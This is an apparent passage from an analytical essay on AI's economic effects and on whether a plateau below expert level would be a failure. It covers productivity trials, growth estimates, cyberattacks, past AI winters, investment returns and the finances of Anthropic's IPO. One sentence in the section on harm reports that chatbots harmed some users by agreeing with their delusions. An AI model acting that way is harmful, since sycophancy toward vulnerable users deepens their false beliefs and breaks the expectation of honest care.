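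AI has already displaced people in some work where errors do little harm. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, copywriters and translators have lost a substantial number of jobs. It is still worth paying the best translators to translate a novel, but many clients only need a good enough translation of a manual or web page.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

In many trials, AI helps weaker workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2023 that customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced agents hardly improved. The assistant had learned from records of good agents' conversations, so it could pass on their habits to beginners but offered the good agents little that was new.

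Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the gap between weaker and stronger consultants was smaller when they used GPT-4. The work of those who had scored below average without AI improved by 43% with it, compared with 17% for those above average. But on one task that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, because they accepted a plausible mistake that they might not have made alone.

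AI below expert level would improve novices' work mainly where they can tell good output from bad. Where spotting mistakes takes expertise, experts may gain more, because they can use the good output and discard the rest. In an experiment in Kenya that fits this pattern, AI advice helped small-business owners who were already doing well and hurt those who were struggling, apparently because the two groups chose different advice to follow.

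Experts don't always gain from AI, though. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers chose 246 tasks, and METR randomly selected which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Firms that ask their staff how much time AI saves may therefore get unreliable answers.

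Starting in August 2025, METR ran a second trial with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now cut the returning programmers' time by 18%, which would let them finish about 22% more tasks an hour. It cut the newcomers' time by 4%. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

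The true gain is probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

If programmers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a trial could greatly understate the time saved. Say a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, which is 38% overall. If she holds back those four, the measured saving would be only 10%. METR also had trouble measuring time when people worked on something else while an agent ran.

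METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggests "material acceleration", while the update calls it only very weak evidence for the size of the change. Both are reasonable. Programmers probably went from losing time to saving it within a year, but we can't tell from this trial how much they now save. The trial shows how a modest improvement can turn a tool that hinders experts into one that helps them, so exactly where a plateau comes matters a good deal.

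### The case for a small economic effect

Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, estimated that year that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most about 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. He multiplied four numbers:

19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% ≈ 0.7%.

- AI could do, or help with, tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy.
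- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%, the average of a 40% saving in a writing experiment and the 14% from customer service.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the tasks.

These rounded inputs give slightly more than his published figure, but both work out to about 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small to notice.

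He thought even this might be too high. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, the evidence on savings comes mostly from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and AI will be harder to use for complex work that depends on context. Allowing for this lowered his estimate to 0.53%.

The argument gets stronger if AI stays below experts, because the steps it can't do become bottlenecks. If a research project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days. If AI instead took over half of the remaining work, still at ten times human speed, the project would take 10 + 9 = 19 days. In this example, taking on more of the expert steps saves more time than making AI infinitely fast at what it already does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a model by Charles Jones and Christopher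 Tonetti with a similar result, in which human labour improves slowly and holds back growth because other tasks can't easily substitute for it.

AI may also save time in ways that benefit nobody. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many filings, neither is more likely to win. The guide to *AI as Normal Technology* predicts such arms races in law and in scientific research.

### Where higher estimates come from

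Arnon (2025) used Acemoglu's method in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He expects AI to raise productivity by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used the same method with results from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and estimated a far larger gain.

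| | Acemoglu | Arnon, with current tools | *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 19.9% | 40% | 19.9% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| Gain on each task | 27% | 25% | 175.1% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% (assumed here) | 57% |
| Result | 0.7% | 1.3% | 19.9% |

Arnon's exposure figure is twice Acemoglu's because it includes more tasks from the same study, in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks by how much of each one AI could do. Acemoglu counted only tasks in which AI could do at least 90% of the work, and Arnon added those in which it could do 50% to 90%. Arnon's approach seems better for AI below expert level, because a tool that does most of a task and leaves the difficult part to a person can still save a lot of time, as long as the person can easily take over.

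The 23% figure is the weakest number in both estimates. It comes from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a custom system to do a task such as inspecting loaves in a bakery. A general chatbot costs much less to put to use. If half of the exposed tasks were worth automating, Acemoglu's multiplication would give 1.5%.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* leaves out this factor, in effect assuming that firms will use AI for every exposed task. Its estimate also depends on models continuing to improve. Workers with AI were 1.81 times as productive as workers without it, and each year's better models cut task times by another 8%. After five years, at the middle of the decade, workers with AI would be 1.813 / 0.92⁵ ≈ 2.75 times as productive as those without it, a gain of 175%.

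But Acemoglu multiplied by the share of labour cost that AI saves, which can't exceed 100%. Making a worker 2.75 times as productive saves 1 − 1/2.75, or 64%, of the labour cost. Using 64% lowers the result from 19.9% to about 7%, or somewhat more if people buy more of what AI makes cheaper.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how much a plateau would reduce the total. If models stopped improving straight away, workers with AI would stay 1.81 times as productive, which saves 45% of labour costs and gives a total of about 5%. Continued progress would multiply that total by 1.4, while using AI for all exposed tasks instead of 23% of them would multiply it by more than four. In this kind of model, how widely firms use AI matters much more than whether it keeps improving.

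But the model is least reliable on the effects that would distinguish a transformation from ordinary progress. It uses a fixed list of tasks AI can do, so it leaves out any new ability that would open a whole profession to AI. Arnon also points out that his projections exclude new products, new kinds of work and AI's effect on innovation.

The highest growth estimates don't apply if AI levels off below expert level. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that forecasts of explosive growth assume AGI and self-improving AI, while low forecasts assume slow adoption and limited demand. Between these, estimates collected in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reach 1.5 percentage points a year or more. Over ten years, 1.5 points a year compounds to 16%, about 24 times Acemoglu's figure.

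### What the 2025 and 2026 figures add

In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this would have raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Those percentages are a quarter of the share of hours, so the estimate is based on workers getting about 25% more done while using AI.

In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% said they used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). Arnon found that earlier technologies such as the personal computer took about a decade to reach 40% to 50% of workers. AI has apparently reached that level in four years, but Gallup's 53% includes people who use it only a few times a year.

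Firms have been slower. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies saw at least some effect on operating profit, no more than before. This may be because firms have bought the tools but not yet reorganised their work, though it may also be that the tools don't help much.

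American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This makes it hard to believe that AI is already adding 1.5 points a year to productivity growth. But this figure can't settle the dispute between Acemoglu and Arnon, since Arnon expected AI to add only 0.01 points in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027. Even if people used AI for 5% of working hours and got 25% more done in them, output per hour would rise by 1.25% in total, or 0.3 points a year since ChatGPT came out, and productivity growth often changes by more than that for other reasons.

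The data on jobs is no clearer. Arnon found that employment in the occupations AI could perform entirely had fallen to 0.75% below its 2021 level, but only about 1% of American workers are in those occupations. In a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) noted that job creation had been near zero over the previous year. The labour force had hardly grown either, so AI isn't necessarily the reason.

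Radiology is a reason not to judge AI's level by employment. Narayanan points out in a talk that official projections show the profession growing for decades, though apparently not because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, AI could surpass experts at their tasks without replacing them. It could also displace translators without matching the best ones.

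### Harm that needs no expert skill

AI can do damage without being good at a job. Piper observed in 2024 that teachers could no longer really assign take-home essays, because so many students had AI write them. To do that, a model only has to write as well as a passable student. Chatbots have also harmed some users by agreeing with their delusions, an effect that the guide to *AI as Normal Technology* cites as one that surprised most observers. Some widely expected effects, such as AI manipulating elections, hadn't happened when the guide came out in 2025.

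Criminals can take advantage of weak AI sooner than firms can. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. He also loses little when an attempt fails. Suppose a skilled hacker spends $50 on each attempt and succeeds once in 100, so each success costs him $5,000. An AI agent that succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, at 10 cents each, brings the cost of a success down to $100. The employer in the earlier example had to pay for review and for the errors it missed, whereas an attacker can skip the review and leave his victims to deal with the errors.

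On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but otherwise of a familiar kind.

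Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has established how many.

Defenders can use AI too, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools for finding software flaws have helped defenders for years. But finding a flaw protects no one until someone fixes it and users install the fix. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic’s Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

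The British centre says that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Large banks can usually manage that. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, many of which lack the staff to stop even attacks that experts would find unremarkable.

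## When a slowdown would count as a failure

AI that stayed below expert level would still put translators out of work and help criminals attack hospitals, so it would not be a failure in the sense of changing nothing. People who call a slowdown a failure usually mean something else, and they often confuse the rate at which AI improves, the level it reaches, and its effect on society.

Suppose AI can do 30% of the work in an office, but the staff use it for only a tenth of that, so it does 3% of the work. If AI never improves again but the staff learn to use it for everything it can do, its share rises to 30%. If AI improves until it can do 60% of the work, but the staff still use it for only a tenth of that, its share rises to just 6%. AI therefore does five times as much of the work in the case where it stopped improving.

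### Four standards of failure

Someone who calls AI a failure could be using any of these standards:

- Usefulness: AI fails if it does no work worth more than the cost of running it.
- Promises: AI fails if it falls short of what its makers said it would do.
- Investment: AI fails if the people who paid for it don't get their money back with a reasonable return.
- History: AI fails if it changes society less than earlier great technologies did.

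AI already meets the usefulness standard, since businesses keep paying for it each month when they could stop. Whether it meets the promises standard depends on whose promises count. Musk promised AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, while many software companies promised only a better search box. Whether it meets the historical standard depends on when someone applies it, because electricity would have failed for its first few decades.

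Whether a slowdown would make an investment in AI a failure depends on the price the investor paid. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By the end of the day, an investor who had paid $83 was up 17% and one who had bought at the opening price was down 13%, though both owned shares in the same company with the same models.

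### Fizzle and Futurama

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, describes five extreme futures without giving odds for any. In two, AI becomes something like a separate and far more powerful species, kind in one and deadly in the other. The remaining three are more relevant to the dispute about whether AI will level off.

In the AI-Fizzle scenario, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. It still replaces or improves some jobs and raises productivity, so it passes the usefulness standard. But it is a disappointment by the expectations of 2023, and the 21st century doesn't become the century of AI.

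In Futurama, AI matters as much as the scientific, industrial or information revolution did. It does many tasks that experts do now, at a small fraction of the cost, and it is superhuman in some fields. People still use it as a tool, and hardly anyone feels inferior to it, just as people don't feel inferior to cars for being slower than them.

AI-Dystopia has similar technical assumptions to Futurama, but in it governments and companies use AI to watch people, and a tiny elite gets rich while many others lose their jobs. Aaronson and Barak say that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. So even if we could forecast precisely what level AI will reach, we wouldn't know whether its effect on society will be good.

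If AI levels off below expert level at some tasks but not others, the result would fit Futurama better than AI-Fizzle, because Futurama requires AI to do many expert tasks, not all. AI can already prove hard theorems, which is one of the abilities listed for Futurama, but it doesn't yet do expert work cheaply across many professions.

The forum LessWrong defines AI-Fizzle by the historical standard alone, as any future in which AI's overall effect stays smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution. By this definition, AI might count as a fizzle even if it changed the world as much as antibiotics did.

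Aaronson and Barak think regulation isn't terribly important if AI fizzles. The recent rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks suggests otherwise.

### Is AI like nuclear power?

Aaronson and Barak compare AI-Fizzle to nuclear power, which excited people at first but still hasn't fulfilled most of its potential decades later. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and is now about 9%. Nuclear power is a failure if judged by what was promised, but a reactor that runs for 40 years is still useful.

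Many people blame politics more than technology for nuclear power's disappointing record. France's record supports this view, since the country gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors based on the same physics as everyone else's. Politics might stop AI as well, and American voters have already turned down dozens of data centres. But a country that bans new data centres can still use AI that runs abroad, whereas importing most of its electricity would be much harder.

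The comparison between AI and nuclear power is weakest on what they sell. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from a coal plant, so nuclear power has to compete mainly on price. AI has done things that nobody could buy before at any price, such as predicting the structures of about 200 million proteins. It is also easier to try, because a small firm can pay for one month of a chatbot but can't buy a small piece of a reactor. The companies that build data centres are more like reactor owners, because they have to spend billions before they know what customers will pay.

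Aaronson and Barak also give a technical reason why AI might fizzle. Its cost could rise so steeply with performance and reliability that people remain cheaper for most jobs. For example, a person might do a task for $100, while AI does it for 10 cents but makes an error 10% of the time. If the employer needs an error rate of 0.1%, the AI's error rate has to halve about 6.6 times, and the final cost depends on how expensive each halving is.

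| Each halving of the error rate multiplies the cost by | Cost per task at 0.1% errors | Wait until AI is cheaper than the person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 | none |
| 3 | $148 | about 5 months |
| 10 | $440,000 | about 8 years |

The waits assume that the cost of a given performance halves every eight months, which is how fast Ho and colleagues found that training had become cheaper. Nobody knows whether the cost of reliability will fall that fast. The fizzle happens only if costs are steep and stay steep, because if they do fall at that rate, even a very steep cost curve delays useful AI by years but doesn't rule it out.

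### What ended in the AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funders lose interest in AI after it has disappointed them. The first big one began around 1974 and the second around 1987.

Early machine translation failed when judged by its usefulness. In 1966 a committee set up by the US National Research Council found that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The council ended its support after spending about $20 million. Machines did learn to translate well decades later, so it would have been wrong to conclude from this failure that they never would.

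Speech recognition disappointed DARPA, the American military's research agency, before it became useful. DARPA hoped for a system that could respond to a pilot's spoken commands, but the one it got understood English only if the speaker said the words in a particular order, and the agency cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. Companies later used techniques from the same line of research in commercial products, and by 2001 the market for speech recognition was worth $4 billion.

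The robotics researcher Hans Moravec blamed his colleagues for the funding cuts of the 1970s. They had promised DARPA too much, he said, and felt that they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. Judged by those promises, the research failed even if it was going well. The historian Thomas Haigh argues that it was going well. Membership of the main association of American AI researchers nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, supposedly the worst years of the AI winter.

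In the second AI winter, the investors were mostly companies. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation had a program called XCON, which applied hand-written rules to customers' orders and saved an estimated $40 million in six years. By 1985 companies were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI, partly on expensive machines built to run the AI language Lisp. In 1987 the half-billion-dollar market for these machines collapsed within a year. The software still worked, but ordinary workstations could run it for less, so the makers of Lisp machines went under. The same could happen to a company that sells the best language model if a cheaper one becomes good enough.

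XCON later became too expensive to maintain because it couldn't learn and made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs. So a technology can meet the usefulness standard for years and then fail it without getting any worse, if the conditions it works in change.

### When investors lose and the technology spreads

Duncan Weldon (2026), in *Is the AI bubble about to go “pop”*, argues that many exciting technologies have attracted huge investment that ended in economic disaster, and that AI looks no different. In several of the best-known cases, though, the technology did well after its investors had lost their money.

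British railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. In the same period, the railway network grew from about 2,400 miles to about 6,000, because companies finished many of the lines that investors had paid for during the mania. The Nasdaq index, full of internet companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took about 15 years to return to its peak. Meanwhile, internet use among American adults rose from about half in 2000 to about three quarters in 2010.

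A technology doesn't disappear when its investors are ruined. Say a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that then earns $1 billion a year more than it costs to run, and the equipment lasts five years. The company gets back only half its money and goes bankrupt, but the data centre stays open because it still earns more than it costs to run. A new owner who buys it for $3 billion makes a good profit and can charge customers less.

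AI investors may leave less behind than railway investors did. A railway line can last a century, while AI chips are out of date within several years. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of the cost of a data centre. After a crash, most of what investors had paid for would soon need replacing at full price. The trained models, buildings and power lines would survive.

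These examples also make new technologies look better than they are, because people remember the bubbles that left something useful behind. Investors lost money on passenger airships too, and hardly anyone has travelled in one since the 1930s.

### The case that a plateau would be a failure

People who think a plateau below expert level would be a failure can point to the money at stake. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Not all of that is for AI, but other companies are also building data centres.

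To recover an investment K over n years with a yearly return of r, its owner has to earn, each year,

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

To earn back $730 billion over five years with a 10% return, the four companies would need $193 billion a year. If they spent $730 billion every year, they would soon be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once and would need $963 billion a year, plus the cost of electricity and staff.

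By comparison, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI and $16.96 billion for Anthropic, or about $108 billion a year between them. The analyst Ben Bajarin puts business spending on software, outside China, at almost $1.5 trillion a year. If AI is only another kind of software, it would have to take nearly two thirds of that spending to bring in $963 billion. That revenue would be much easier to reach if businesses could also pay for AI with money they now spend on wages.

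AI companies tell investors that AI can do people's work from start to finish. *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August report in *The Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic would put its potential market at more than $30 trillion a year, close to the entire output of the United States. The investor Alex Brunicki told Nolan that such a figure makes sense only if AI does the whole job, so that its market is the wages people would have earned. If AI needs an expert to check and finish its work, that reasoning fails.

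Anthropic's costs are more certain than its income. Tully counts $630 billion in computing contracts, and Anthropic has to pay 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The $441 billion equals six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But many of its customers pay by usage and have made no multiyear commitment, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Five customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue.

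OpenAI is further from making a profit. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter.

A plateau would also make it harder to charge high prices, which a company can do for the best model as long as the others are behind. If the best models stop improving, rivals and free models catch up, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If that is right, Anthropic expects to fail commercially if its models stop improving and its rivals' models don't.

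Investors could lose out even if growth slows without stopping. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. If the growth rate keeps falling by two-thirds each quarter, it will be close to zero within a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that revenue would then be about $82 billion next year. Someone who invested at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over a decade, less than the roughly 5% from a US government bond. This estimate is generous because it assumes that after next year, Anthropic's revenue grows as fast as that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in its best decade. If revenue next year were $193 billion instead, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

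Other people would share the losses. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned in November that AI investment could threaten financial stability if profits merely arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). In December the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that a fall in AI shares combined with high energy prices could cut world growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028. The OECD doesn't expect this to happen, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026). But the estimate shows that AI could do harm by disappointing investors, even where the technology works.

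### The reply

Much of this case rests on what AI companies might have to earn oneday, and Anthropic's current finances are better than its official loss suggests. That loss was $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but nearly all of it came from notes that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and under accounting rules Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Tully reports that Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent. In the third quarter it lost $567 million from operations, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue.

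Anthropic's revenue comes from the models it already has. At the end of 2025 it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, and by the second quarter of 2026 it took in more than two dollars. Its customers could also spend much more. Half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and Fried reports that these payments make up less than 0.1% of their total costs. If the companies raised that share to 0.5%, their payments would increase at least fivefold without any further progress in AI.

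Anthropic doesn't need anything like $30 trillion either. Nolan reports that it hopes for close to $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of $30 trillion and about 13% of Bajarin's estimate for business software. Useful tools that stay below expert level could plausibly bring in that much.

The $963 billion figure is also based on companies continuing to spend at the present rate. If AI stopped improving, they would have less reason to build bigger data centres, and AI labs could spend less on training. Each lab would still worry that cutting back would let a rival get ahead. But if progress had really stopped for everyone, no lab could get ahead by spending more, and the money saved would go towards repaying investors.

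A plateau would probably be a failure for people who invested in AI companies at recent prices. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, or 26 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. In October 1999, a group of 199 internet companies was worth about 21 times its yearly sales. Anthropic's revenue is growing faster and the company is close to breaking even, but at that price investors are paying mostly for growth that hasn't happened yet.

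The same plateau could benefit customers. If competition drives down the price of a useful model, most of what investors lose goes to the people who use it. A clinic that pays a tenth as much for the same model is better off, even if the company that trained the model goes bankrupt.

### Right about direction, wrong about speed?

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) calls himself a responsible sceptic and examines three predictions that many people in AI safety make: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far better than any human, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. He points out that each prediction combines a claim about direction with claims about speed and scale.

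Williams is broadly sympathetic to the doubters because events as extreme as the ones predicted are rare, so he thinks people should start out sceptical. But he argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that progress will be slower and more uneven, and the result less powerful, than enthusiasts expect. They don't show that AI is heading in a different direction. He adds that none of these arguments is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the enthusiasts might be right about speed as well.

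The distinction is a good answer to anyone who treats slower progress as proof that AI was all hype. If AI takes 20 years instead of three to transform medicine, patients in 2046 won't call it a failure. But Williams's argument helps investors less, because they have bet on speed and scale. People who bought internet shares in March 2000 were right about the direction, but many still lost most of their money.

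It also applies better to slow progress than to a stall. If AI stopped for good below expert level in medicine, the enthusiasts would have been wrong about whether it would reach that level, as well as when. But many of the sceptics Williams defends, including Narayanan, don't predict a permanent stall.

### Stall, slowdown and uneven ceiling compared

Official forecasts also distinguish a stall from a slowdown. In early 2026 the OECD published four scenarios for AI up to 2030, all of which it considered plausible. In these, progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or speeds up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a similar view, and mentions shortages of data or energy as possible causes of a slowdown or plateau.

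The OECD's four scenarios concern AI progress in general, so a forecaster who expects AI to level off in some fields but not others can't simply choose one of them. Progress might speed up in mathematics, for example, while it stalls in legal strategy.

An uneven ceiling is the hardest outcome for investors to price, because AI's value would depend on how much the work it masters is worth. Suppose the world has 30 million professional programmers, who cost their employers an average of $50,000 a year, or $1.5 trillion in total. If AI did half of their work and the companies selling it kept half of the savings, those companies would earn $375 billion a year. That is more than three times the present combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but well short of $963 billion, so AI would have to be worth a good deal in other fields too.

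In the table, a stall means AI never gets better than the models of December 2026. Slow progress means AI keeps improving in every field, but at a fraction of the recent rate. An uneven ceiling means AI passes experts in work that can be checked but levels off below them in tasks that require judgment.

| Would it be a failure by the standard of … | Stall now | Slow progress | Uneven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
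| Usefulness | No. AI already does work that customers pay for. | No. It would do more such work each year. | No. It would be better than experts at some valuable work. |
| Promises | Yes, for promises of AI that outdoes people at everything. More modest promises have already come true. | Yes, for promises with a date. The others could still come true. | Partly. AI would keep promises about mathematics and code but not those about replacing whole professions. |
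| Investment | Probably, for people who paid recent prices. Earlier investors could still make money. | It depends on how slow. At a $2 trillion valuation, one bad year for Anthropic's growth could be enough. | It depends on whether checkable work is worth enough to pay for the data centres. |
| History | Uncertain. AI might match the personal computer after decades of adoption, but probably not electricity. | Probably not, though it could take decades to tell. | Probably not, if AI also speeds up science. This is close to Futurama. |
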